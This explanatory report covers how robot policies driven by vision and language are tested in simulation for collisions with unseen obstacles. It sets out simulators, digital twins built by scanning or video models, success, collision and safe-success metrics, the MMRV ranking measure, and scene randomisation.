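# Testing robot policies in simulation for unseen obstacles and scenes

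## Robot policies driven by vision and language, and how a simulated test works

A robot policy is a learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings and a person's instructions into movements. For a long time, researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. Many newer policies start from large models already trained on images and text from the web, and a single one can attempt many different requests in rooms that are not in its training data. Before developers trust a robot arm, a wheeled robot or a drone near people and breakable things, they usually test its policy in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot, its cameras and its surroundings. They are particularly worried about unexpected obstacles that look like nothing in the training data.

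### What the policies take in and put out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, trace the name to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. They write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ contains the camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint readings. The output $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$ is a "chunk" of $H$ future actions. For an arm, each action typically specifies where the gripper should go and how it should turn, and the robot's ordinary control system then computes the joint movements (*MANGO*, 2026).

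Most VLAs keep no record of earlier images, so if the gripper blocks the camera's view of a mug, the mug disappears from the policy's input. Chunks also delay the policy's response to obstacles, because the later actions in a chunk are based on images from before the chunk began.

Researchers disagree on which systems count as vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) includes only models that generate control commands directly, and excludes those that choose from a set of ready-made skills. Kadam and Parsa also include layered systems such as NaVILA, in which a vision-language model issues mid-level commands and a separately trained walking controller carries them out. Testers need to know which kind of system they are testing, because either layer may have caused the collision when a layered robot hits something.

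For robots that travel, the corresponding task is vision-and-language navigation (VLN), in which the robot follows a text instruction to move through a place. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) set out the version in which the robot moves freely through a scanned building. The agent (the policy and its simulated body) has one forward-facing camera that records colour and depth. At each step it can move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop to declare that it has arrived. *NaVid* (2024) uses only the instruction and the video so far from a single colour camera, so it has to infer the distance to obstacles from the images. Other navigation models output a path of waypoints, and one of them, NavFoM, covers drones and cars as well as wheeled and four-legged robots.

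### Why hardware trials are slow, costly and risky

A rollout (in navigation, an episode) is one run of a policy from a starting scene until it succeeds, fails or times out. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full comparison of OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, against its rivals took more than 2,500 real-robot rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions. This required more than 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per rollout. According to *X2Real* (2026), a person often has to arrange the scene, reset it afterwards, watch for danger and judge whether the robot succeeded. Developers then repeat much of this work for every training configuration and saved version they want to compare.

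Some of the labour can be automated. Zhou and colleagues built test cells in which learned models reset the scene and judge success, and a cell ran about 500 rollouts a day with three human interventions. But each new task still took one to three hours of human effort to set up, so the method suits a task that runs for weeks better than a test that needs a different obstacle every few minutes. *RoboWorld* (2026) also lists safety and physical access to the test site among the remaining limits.

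The risk of damaging equipment can distort the data from hardware tests. Zhou and colleagues confine the arm in their cells to a safe workspace so that a poor policy cannot wreck it, and their software restarts motors that fail after a collision. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports a hardware test of an early, barely trained version of a policy called RT-1 on opening and closing drawers. The operators stopped after two trials because they judged that the policy might damage the robot, and the results list its score as zero. The policies most likely to hit things may therefore be the least tested on hardware.

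### What a simulator consists of

A simulator has a physics engine, which calculates how the world changes when the robot acts, and a renderer, which draws what the robot's cameras would record. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulation as an approximation of the real world's dynamics and of the real sensors, and no simulator reproduces either exactly.

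The physics engine advances the scene in very small steps. SIMPLER, the simulated test suite that Li and colleagues built, runs about 500 steps per simulated second. The policy issues only three or five commands in that time, depending on the robot, so about 167 or 100 steps pass between commands. Physics engines simplify contact the most. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators commonly model contact at single points or with a spring and damper.

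Each object in the scene has two shapes. The renderer draws a detailed visible surface, and the physics engine uses a simplified shape, the collision geometry, to determine whether two things touch. Li and colleagues generate the collision geometry with CoACD, a program that breaks an object into convex pieces, and sometimes adjust the result by hand, for instance by flattening the bottom of a can. The policy receives pictures of the visible shape only, but the collision count depends on the collision geometry. If a mug's collision geometry fills in the loop of the handle, a fingertip passing through the loop counts as a collision even though the picture shows empty space. An object also needs a mass and a friction value, which affect whether it slides or tips when something bumps it. Li and colleagues took typical material densities from a web search or GPT-4.

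With this setup, one SIMPLER scene runs about seven times faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card, with no risk of damaging physical equipment.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a robot arm is told to "put the carrot in the bowl", and a mug unlike any in the policy's training data stands between the two. The tester first **builds the scene** and lines up the simulated camera with the real one. SIMPLER has a similar task, with a plate instead of a bowl. The carrot starts on one corner of a 15 cm square on the tabletop and the plate on another. The 12 possible placements, each with two carrot orientations, give 24 starting scenes.

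The tester next **places the obstacle**, setting the mug where it blocks the straight path from carrot to bowl. The mug is then an unseen obstacle, meaning an object that the robot must not hit and whose shape, look or position was not in the training data. It may still be in plain view of the camera, since "unseen" refers to training. The whole scene is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it differs from the training scenes in at least one respect.

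Unlike an obstacle, a distractor is an object that may confuse the policy but that the robot is allowed to touch. A second orange vegetable beside the bowl would be a distractor. SIMPLER includes distractors, and for one version of RT-1, changing their number shifted simulated success by about 8 percentage points, compared with 47 for changing the camera angle. That result does not show how often the arm hit the extra objects. The same mug can be an obstacle or a distractor, and because the instruction does not mention it, the tester has to decide beforehand whether contact with it counts.

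Then the tester **runs the policy**. The renderer draws the camera image, the policy returns a chunk of actions, the simulated controller moves the joints, and the physics engine advances the simulation until the policy needs a new image. This loop repeats until the carrot is in the bowl, the attempt has clearly failed, or time runs out.

To **detect contact**, the physics engine checks at each simulation step which collision geometries touch, and the tester's software records the results. Some contact is necessary, since the gripper cannot lift a carrot without touching it, so the test needs a list of forbidden pairs: gripper and mug, forearm and mug, and perhaps the carried carrot and the mug. RoboLab, a simulation platform from NVIDIA, automatically logs gripper collisions, dropped objects, and grasps of the wrong object.

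One rollout with one mug in one place proves very little, so the tester will **repeat the run over many scenes**, changing the mug, its position, the lighting and the layout. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and another VLA, π0, both score above 90% on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most often, but that both fell to 0% when a harder variant moved the objects slightly from their training positions. NVIDIA points out that a policy trained and tested in the same simulated environment may only have memorised the setup. *RoboLab* (2026) instead tests policies meant for real robots on 120 simulated tasks and measures how sensitive they are to controlled changes.

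Last, the tester will **compare with hardware** by setting out a real carrot, bowl and mug in some of the same arrangements and running the same policy on the robot. Each arrangement tested both ways is a paired trial. The difference between the policy's behaviour in simulation and on the robot is the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for differences between the two environments. The distinction is useful because an imperfect simulator can still predict a policy's behaviour well if the policy doesn't depend on the imperfect part.

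### Failed, unsafe, or both

A rollout can fail safely, as when the arm drops the carrot on the bare table and stops, or succeed unsafely, as when it pushes the mug aside on its way to the bowl. The invented numbers below show how 100 rollouts of the carrot test might come out.

| | Mug untouched | Mug touched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot in the bowl | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Carrot not in the bowl | 20 | 10 | 30 |
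| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task (here 70%). The collision rate is the share that touch something forbidden (here 25%). The safe-success rate is the share that complete the task without touching anything forbidden (here 55%). The violation rate is a broader measure, the share of rollouts that break any stated safety rule, such as a speed limit near a person.

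The success and collision rates don't determine the safe-success rate. If 70% of rollouts succeed and 25% have a collision, the safe-success rate could be anywhere from 45%, if every collision happened in a successful rollout, to 70%, if every collision happened in a failed one. The tester has to record both outcomes for each rollout and count those that succeeded without a collision.

In navigation the difference is large. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examines six published VLN agents in simulation, under the common setting that lets an agent slide along obstacles it hits. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful episodes included contact. If an agent succeeded in 60% of episodes and made contact in half of those, its safe-success rate would be 30%. When the simulator blocked forward motion instead of letting the agent slide, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so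 part of the original success had depended on sliding. Some developers do report the safe-success rate. Kadam and Parsa cite AsyncVLA, a navigation system that reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials.

### Scoring the simulator against the robot

Once several policies have both real and simulated scores, the tester can ask how well the simulator did. Let policy $i$ have real score $R_i$ and simulated score $S_i$, and let $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{S}$ be the averages over all $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation,

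$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2 \, \sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}},$$

measures how closely the pairs of scores lie on a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line.

Li and colleagues argue that a developer choosing between policies mainly needs the right order, and that a mistake matters more when the policies really are far apart. They therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). A pair of policies $i$, $j$ is violated when the simulator reverses its real order, and the violation costs $|R_i - R_j|$, the real difference between the two. Pairs in the right order cost nothing. MMRV takes the largest cost for each policy and averages over the policies:

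$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 for a violated pair and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and 0 means that the simulator reversed no pair.

Take three policies for the carrot test, again with invented scores.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
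| A | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 0.10 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 0 |

The real scores average 46.7 and the simulated ones 31.7. Multiplying each policy's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 516.7. The squared deviations add up to 466.7 for the real scores and 716.7 for the simulated ones, so $r = 516.7 / \sqrt{466.7 \times 716.7} \approx 0.89$. The simulator ranks only one pair in the wrong order, A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.10, so MMRV is $(0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 \approx 0.067$. Although both figures look good, a developer who relied on the simulator would pick B, when A is the best policy on the robot.

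Much the same happened in SIMPLER's own carrot task. In 24 real trials per policy, RT-1-X succeeded 0% of the time, Octo-Base 25% and Octo-Small 8.3%. In simulation the rates were 4.2%, 8.3% and 9.7%, which wrongly put Octo-Small ahead of Octo-Base. The task's $r$ was 0.575 and its MMRV was 0.111. Li and colleagues ran each Octo model with three random seeds, for a total of 72 simulated rollouts per model, so Octo-Small led by one success, seven to six.

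Neither measure shows whether a simulator overrates every policy by the same amount, because adding 20 points to all the simulated scores leaves $r$ and the order of the policies unchanged. *DreamFAR* (2026), which tests a learned simulator, gives an example of general optimism. Over six combinations of policy and task, with 32 rollouts of each on the robot and in the simulator, $r$ was 0.71, but the simulator tended to show more progress on the task than the robot made. A developer can tolerate this when choosing between policies, but it is a more serious fault when a collision rate is used to predict how often the arm will hit the mug.

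## How simulated copies of real scenes are built

A simulated collision rate is accurate only if each simulated obstacle, such as a mug, is in the right place and has a solid surface where the real one does. A simulated copy of one real scene is called a digital twin, and artists used to model every object in it by hand. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that the copy doesn't need to be exact, as long as the simulated scores rise and fall with the real ones. Later methods keep that aim but replace much of the hand work with scans and generated objects, and some replace the physics engine with a video model.

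The agreement figures for SIMPLER, PolaRiS and SimFoundry, the three systems with the most detailed checks below, compare task success or progress in simulation with the same measure on hardware. They don't compare how often the robot hit something, so a tester who cares about collisions also has to look at how each method produces solid surfaces.

### SIMPLER: matching the arm's motion and the camera's picture

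SIMPLER takes a policy trained on real data and tries to remove two reasons it might behave differently in a simulator. The simulated arm may respond differently to the same command, and the simulated image may not look like the real one.

The correction for the arm is called system identification. A robot's controller pulls each joint towards its target rather like a spring with a damper, and the stiffness and damping values determine how closely the arm follows its commands. Li and colleagues took demonstrations from existing public datasets, which record both the commands and the gripper's resulting path. They replayed the same commands in the simulator, with no policy involved, and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed:

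$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert_2 \; + \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert R_i - R'_i \rVert_F\right).$$

Here $x_i$ and $R_i$ are the real gripper's position and orientation at step $i$ of $T$, and $x'_i$ and $R'_i$ are the simulated ones. The left-hand sum is the average distance between the two grippers, and the right-hand sum is half the average angle between their orientations. A search program tries different stiffness and damping values, keeps the best pair, and searches again in a narrower range, for three rounds total.

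With the real controller's own stiffness and damping values, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up in the recording, but with the fitted values it picked the can up. Li and colleagues also tried two worse settings on the can task. As the loss rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and then 0.432, MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and then 0.100, meaning the simulator made more serious mistakes in ranking the policies. An error large enough to make the gripper miss a can would also change how closely it passes a mug.

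SIMPLER uses a technique from film-making to make its simulated images resemble the real scene. The tester takes the first frame of a video of a real trial and erases the robot and movable objects with an inpainting tool, which fills the gaps with plausible background. The simulator then draws its own robot and objects over this background. To make them look real, the tester projects textures from photographs onto the simulated objects and recolours the arm. One of the two robots appears to change colour as it moves through the light, so Li and colleagues average its results over four colourings.

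Matching only part of a simulated image to the real one can be worse than matching none of it. Li and colleagues tested this with three policies on opening and closing drawers.

| Parts matched to the real scene | Gap between real and simulated success | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.272 | 0.087 |
| Drawer and robot | 0.328 | 0.087 |
| Background | 0.198 | 0.087 |
| Background and drawer | 0.253 | 0.142 |
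| Background, drawer and robot | 0.136 | 0.050 |

They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image disturb policies. Three policies are a small sample, but the possibility matters for anyone who adds an obstacle. A mug with an artificial-looking surface in an otherwise photorealistic scene might change the policy's behaviour because of how it is drawn.

Some policies are very sensitive to visual details such as the colour of the robot's arm. Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of the recoloured arms. RT-1-X was much less affected. Li and colleagues then tested this sensitivity on hardware for the first time by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and found the same difference between the two policies that the simulation had predicted.

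As an alternative to careful matching, SIMPLER also lets the tester vary the lighting, textures and background heavily and average the policy's score over all the variants, in the hope that the errors cancel. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on six policies.

| Task | $r$, matched picture | $r$, averaged variants | MMRV, matched picture | MMRV, averaged variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
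| Pick up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.031 | 0.084 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.942 | 0.486 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 0.143 |

Li and colleagues recommend matching, which has better average results across the three tasks, but most of the difference comes from the drawer task. On the other two tasks, the correlations are about equal, and averaging is slightly ahead on one. The study covers about 1,500 evaluation episodes on two types of robot, mostly with rigid objects.

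In SIMPLER, the mug has a collision shape only if the tester adds it as a simulated object. Its 3D model can come from a public library, a scan or a reconstruction from a single photograph, and the tester then scales it to the real mug's size. If the mug is left in the background photograph, it still appears in the policy's camera images, but the physics engine has no object there, so the arm passes through it and the software logs no contact. The image would also look wrong when the gripper should be behind the mug, because the simulator always draws the robot in front of the photograph.

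The pasted background also lacks accurate shadows, which can help a policy judge how high the gripper is above the table. It only works with a fixed camera, since a photograph can't show the scene from a new angle. Many recent VLAs use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with every action, so SIMPLER can't test them.

### PolaRiS: scanning the scene in three dimensions

*POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) replaced the flat photograph with a scene that a simulated camera can view from any direction. The tester walks around the real scene filming it for two to five minutes, with a printed calibration board in view to fix the scale and show which way is up. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, then represents the scene as a large collection of small, soft-edged coloured disks, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The software adjusts each disk's position, orientation,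 size, colour and opacity until the rendered disks reproduce the video.

The disks give a realistic picture, but a physics engine can't compute collisions with them. PolaRiS therefore uses the disks to calculate the distance to each surface, combines these distances into a 3D grid, and extracts a mesh, a surface made of connected triangles. The physics engine uses the mesh for collisions, and the renderer draws the disks. Both come from the same scan, but the mesh is an approximation, so a thin or poorly filmed part could look right in the picture but be missing or too thick in the mesh.

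The robot needs its own scan, which testers can reuse in every scene. PolaRiS attaches each disk on the arm to the rigid part it belongs to, so the drawn arm moves exactly with the simulated one. When the joints move to configuration $q$, a disk centred at $\mu$ on part $\ell$ moves to $R_\ell(q)\,\mu + t_\ell(q)$, where $R_\ell$ and $t_\ell$ are that part's rotation and shift.

Movable objects need a different method because a clean, closed surface is hard to get from video. Jain and colleagues photograph each object and pass the pictures to TRELLIS, a generative model that outputs a complete 3D object and fills in the sides the camera missed. The user then places the objects in the scene and defines what counts as success. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

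PolaRiS can misrepresent a mug in two ways. If the mug is on the table when the tester films the background, it becomes part of the fixed scene, so the arm can hit it but it will never slide, tip or spill. If the tester generates the mug separately, it can move, but any side not shown in the photographs is a guess. An error of a centimetre at the back of the mug would rarely change whether the carrot reaches the bowl, but it could easily change whether the forearm touches the mug on the way.

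Scanning alone did not make the scores reliable. The first version of *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment to find out why, using a policy called π0-FAST. When the policy received real camera images but the real arm moved to the positions that the simulated arm had reached, performance did not drop. When the policy received simulated images and the real arm carried out its actions, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. The simulated images were therefore the main problem. But the only simulated physics the experiment tested was the arm's motion. The objects were real when the policy received real images, so the result does not show whether simulated contact with an object such as a mug is accurate.

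Jain and colleagues trained the policy a little further before testing it, to get it used to simulated images without teaching it the task. They collected about 350 demonstrations by remote control in 15 simulated scenes and mixed them with the policy's original data, so that simulated examples made up 10% of the total. A thousand training steps were enough, and longer training made the simulated results agree less closely with those on hardware. None of the 15 scenes or their objects appeared in the test.

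After this step, the policy in the simulator no longer exactly matches the one on the robot, because the hardware trials use the original version. Jain and colleagues accept this because they only need the adjusted policies to rank in the same order as the originals. The mismatch is harder to accept in an obstacle test, where extra training could make a policy better or worse at avoiding a mug. The simulated collision rate would then describe a policy that nobody intends to deploy.

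Jain and colleagues checked their simulation against hardware using five policies in six scenes, with 20 real rollouts for each combination (600 in total). They report an average correlation of $r = 0.83$ (0.9 in the paper's first version). The lowest value for any scene was 0.81, calculated without the resampling they use to estimate uncertainty. The scores measure progress, with partial credit for reaching, lifting and placing an object, so a rollout that knocks over a mug can still get full marks.

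Jain and colleagues also compared PolaRiS with RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test general-purpose policies on real robots, and found a correlation of $r = 0.98$. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four of the five policies, as RoboArena had no results for the other one. RoboArena also includes soft objects and complicated contact, which PolaRiS does not simulate. They present PolaRiS as a cheap aid during development that doesn't replace hardware trials, and say that its absolute scores still need a lot of improvement.

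### SimFoundry and RobotArena ∞: automatic scenes from video

PolaRiS still needs a person to photograph the objects and arrange the scene. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, automated most of this work. Their system needs only one ordinary video, and it handles the objects one at a time:

1. It picks a frame, by default the first one, and estimates how far away each pixel is.
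2. A vision-language model lists the objects in view. Another model cuts one object out of the image, an inpainting model fills the hole, and the cycle repeats until no objects are left.
3. A generative model turns each cut-out into a 3D object, and a further program works out its position and orientation.
4. CoACD, the program that SIMPLER also uses, builds the collision shapes, and the vision-language model estimates mass and friction.
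5. A physics engine pushes apart any objects that overlap and lets the scene settle.

The process takes about five minutes per object. It can also build drawers and cupboards that open, using a model to identify the moving parts and their hinges. In SIMPLER, building the cabinet by hand was the most laborious part of the work.

Automation introduces new errors. If the bowl hides the mug in the chosen frame, or the vision-language model leaves the mug off its list, the mug gets no collision shape of its own. Ranawaka and colleagues therefore tell users to start filming from a clear viewpoint. They also report that the image model sometimes produces malformed or duplicate objects. The default 3D generator can't handle transparent materials, so a drinking glass would be a poor choice of obstacle unless the tester switches to another generator.

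The physics engine can also spoil an obstacle test by pushing overlapping objects apart. If the mug and the bowl are almost touching in the real scene, small errors can make their simulated copies overlap. The engine will then separate them, and Ranawaka and colleagues note that objects may drift from their estimated positions as the scene settles. A shift of a few millimetres hardly affects an ordinary pick-and-place task, but it matters a great deal if the gap beside the mug is only slightly wider than the gripper.

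An F1 score measures how accurately the system reconstructs shapes. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the simulated surface covers the real one and adds little extra. Over 12 scenes, the automatic system scored 0.81 to 0.92, and three minutes of human adjustment per object raised the range to 0.93 to 0.99. The scenes in the robot experiments also had a few minutes of human adjustment, so the agreement with hardware reported below is not for a fully automatic system.

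Simulated and real scores agreed closely over seven tasks and five policies, with a mean correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018, without extra training in simulation. On three of the tasks, however, Ranawaka and colleagues tested only three policies, so a high correlation could easily arise by chance. If the simulated and real scores were independent and normally distributed, $r$ would still reach at least 0.88 about one time in six.

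The individual scores in this table show differences between real and simulated success that a correlation can hide. Each cell gives real success followed by simulated success, in per cent.

| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | GR00T N1.7 | DreamZero | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100 / 34 | 100 / 64 | 40 / 0 | not tested | not tested | 0.883 |
| Marker in cup | 40 / 40 | 92 / 88 | 28 / 28 | 88 / 88 | 88 / 80 | 0.995 |
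| Clear table | 0 / 12 | 40 / 36 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 28 | 16 / 28 | 0.810 |

Putting a marker in a cup worked almost equally well in simulation and on the robot. In the dishware task, π0 succeeded every time on the robot but only about a third of the time in simulation, even though MMRV was 0, the best possible score. In the table-clearing task, success rates were mostly higher in simulation than on the robot. Only the marker task's simulated scores were close enough to the real ones to predict how often the robot will fail, and a tester could not have known this without the hardware trials.

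A simulator that underestimates success may also underestimate collisions. If the simulated arm keeps failing to grasp the carrot, it never carries the carrot past the mug. The real arm, which grasps it more reliably, would have more chances to hit something.

Ranawaka and colleagues think that small reconstruction errors are especially harmful for policies trained on a single task, because they push the policy outside the situations it was trained on. On all three tasks where they used such policies, the policies scored lower in simulation than in the real world, except for one that scored zero in both. Starting the simulated rollouts partway through the task, for example with the drawer already open, raised the mean correlation between simulated and real scores on these tasks from 0.902 to 0.951.

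SimFoundry can also turn a twin into digital cousins, which are varied scenes that keep the real one's function and rough geometry. For example, it might give the mug a different handle or move it to the other side of the bowl. These cousins are a convenient source of new obstacles, but SimFoundry prompts its image model for everyday objects and rejects anything unusual in a second check. That is sensible for training data, though it removes some of the strange shapes that a tester may most want to try. The correlation of 0.911 comes from the reconstructed twins, so it doesn't show that scores in cousin scenes are equally trustworthy.

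A policy's score in simulation can be misleading if the policy was trained in the same simulated scene used to test it. In one experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues trained a policy for a two-armed robot to throw away rubbish, using only data from the twin. It succeeded in 97% of simulated rollouts but in none on the real robot. Adding nine cousin objects to the training data raised the real success rate to 28%, while the simulated rate stayed at 97%.

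*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also builds scenes automatically, for several types of robot. People compare videos of the rollouts and choose the better one, and a vision-language model also scores them. Like SIMPLER, the system pastes in the background from real images, so it has the same problems with wrist cameras and with any mug left in the photograph. Its direct check against hardware covered one task, which is too little to show how well it would predict a robot's performance on other tasks, let alone collisions with objects new to the robot.

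### Video models: predicting the picture without physics

The methods so far all use a physics engine to calculate contact. A learned video model instead uses the current camera images and the robot's next actions to predict what the cameras will record. The policy then chooses its next actions from the predicted images, and this repeats until a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. The tester needs no meshes, masses or friction values, and can start from a single set of photographs.

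In such a model, the mug is only a pattern in the images. It has no collision shape, and nothing forces the model to keep it solid, so the arm may appear to pass through it. The mug may also slide away before the gripper reaches it, or fail to reappear after the gripper blocks the view. The model produces no contact log, so someone has to judge from the predicted video whether the arm touched the mug, even if the contact was on the side hidden from the camera.

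Jain and colleagues ran the policies from their PolaRiS study in Ctrl-World, an open video model, and had people score the results. They report that the videos often showed made-up events when the robot handled objects, which made them hard to score. The resulting scores ranked the policies in the wrong order, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.23. The errors occurred during contact, the part of the rollout that an obstacle test depends on.

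*WorldEval* (2025) addresses a problem that arises before the robot touches anything, which is that a video model may not follow the robot's actions. Feeding in raw actions often produced videos in which the arm moved differently from the commands, so *WorldEval* uses the policy's internal representation of each action instead. In paired trials with real robots, predicted and real success were strongly correlated. The paper proposes using the system to catch dangerous actions before a new policy runs on hardware. That also requires realistic contact, because a video can follow every command exactly and still show a mug offering no resistance when the arm hits it.

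The largest comparison with real trials is in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The team adapted Google's Veo video model to follow robot actions and keep several camera views consistent. It then compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot. It also tested altered scenes, using an image-editing model to add new objects for the robot to handle, distractors and backgrounds. The team reports that the system predicted the relative performance of the policies in both the familiar and the altered scenes. It also used the system to search for unsafe behaviour.

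This study is much closer to an unseen-obstacle test than the other video-model studies, because new objects were in the scene. But predicting which policy does better around a new object is easier than predicting what happens when the arm hits it. Jain and colleagues also describe this study's scenes as narrower than their own, where the open model failed. To trust a video model's collision rate, a tester would need to run real trials in which the arm hits unfamiliar objects and check that the predicted video shows the same contacts.

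## How unseen obstacles are placed and scenes are randomised

A digital twin reproduces one arrangement of carrot, bowl and mug. An obstacle test needs many, so the tester has to decide what may change from one scene to the next, and by how much. It helps to write each scene as a list of parameters:

$$\xi = (\text{objects, positions, lighting, textures, camera, friction, instruction}).$$

A test is then a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over such lists, and each rollout starts from one draw. One draw might put a tall green mug 12 cm from the carrot, with a lamp on the left and the instruction "place the carrot in the bowl". For a wheeled robot or a drone, the list would also contain furniture, doorways and the starting position.

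The collision rate depends on this distribution as well as on the policy. If the tester moves every mug 10 cm further from the arm's path, the rate will probably fall even though the policy is the same. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges used to sample the scenes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors in the tabletop tasks of LIBERO: the object layout, the camera, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. Added objects come from a set of 416, background textures come from a set of 950, and the camera moves to as much as twice its original distance. The benchmark does not vary friction or mass, so a policy can score well without having to handle slippery objects.

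The ranges should also resemble the conditions the robot will meet. In *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on putting a spoon on a towel under different simulated shadows. It succeeded 49% of the time with soft shadows, 12% with no shadows and 0% with hard-edged ones, compared with 42% on the real robot. They note that hard-edged shadows are uncommon indoors. A tester who randomises the lamps but renders only hard shadows could record many failures that the real robot would rarely have.

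### Randomising for training and for testing

Domain randomisation, which means drawing scene properties at random, began as a way to train policies. In 2016 Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine used it to teach a drone to avoid indoor collisions from rendered images alone. Josh Tobin and colleagues followed in 2017. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, credit them with the idea that random textures, lighting and camera settings let a network trained in simulation guide real grasps. In the notation that Jin and colleagues use, training looks for the policy $f$ with the smallest average error over the randomised scenes:

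$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \xi)}\; \ell\big(f(x), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is what the camera records in scene $\xi$, $y$ is the correct action and $\ell$ is the penalty for getting it wrong. The simulated scenes don't have to match reality, as long as they vary so widely that a real scene looks like one more variation.

A tester, by contrast, randomises scenes to find out what the policy does in situations that its training did not cover. If the test scenes come from $p_{\text{train}}$, the test score estimates the same average that training has already optimised. A good score then shows that the policy copes with new scenes drawn from the training ranges, but not that it can handle a mug outside those ranges. Wide randomisation in training also makes unseen obstacles harder to find. If the policy has trained with hundreds of random mugs, another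 mug is hardly an unseen obstacle, and the tester may need a different kind of object, such as a kettle.

Keeping the training and test distributions separate takes care. Fei and colleagues built a training set of more than 20,000 varied trajectories and used it to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more precise successor to OpenVLA. The added objects and background textures in the training set were separate from those in the test, but the camera angles differed by only 5°. Success under changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but much of that gain may come from the model having seen almost the same views in training. The official protocol, which *DIVA* (2026) follows, avoids this overlap by training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations.

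### High scores from memorised layouts

LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each test task keeps the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal of a training task, and that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. The paper's benchmark, also named LIBERO-PRO, makes larger changes while keeping the tasks feasible. In one of its four groups of tasks, the newer π0.5 still had a 38% success rate after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 dropped to 0%.

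A policy might fail with a moved object because it can't adjust its grasp, or because it isn't locating the object at all. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes with a task in which the arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on empty space. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. These individual demonstrations don't show how often such failures occur, but they are hard to explain unless the policy is largely replaying a path it learned in training.

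In an obstacle test, a policy that replays one path will hit every mug on that path and miss every mug beside it, without reacting to any of them. A low collision rate could therefore mean only that the tester put most of the mugs off the path.

Fei and colleagues found a similar weakness when they split the layout factor in two. For five of their ten models, including π0, adding extra objects to the table lowered success only slightly, while moving the target object lowered it much more. They conclude that the policies have learned where the target usually is, rather than what it is. They also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success barely changed in the group of tasks built around picking out different objects. Adding "and don't touch the mug" to the instruction would probably have little effect on such a policy.

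Newer policies do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, where OpenVLA had reached 15.6%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the same trained model scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training. This drop between the two benchmarks is smaller than it was in 2025.

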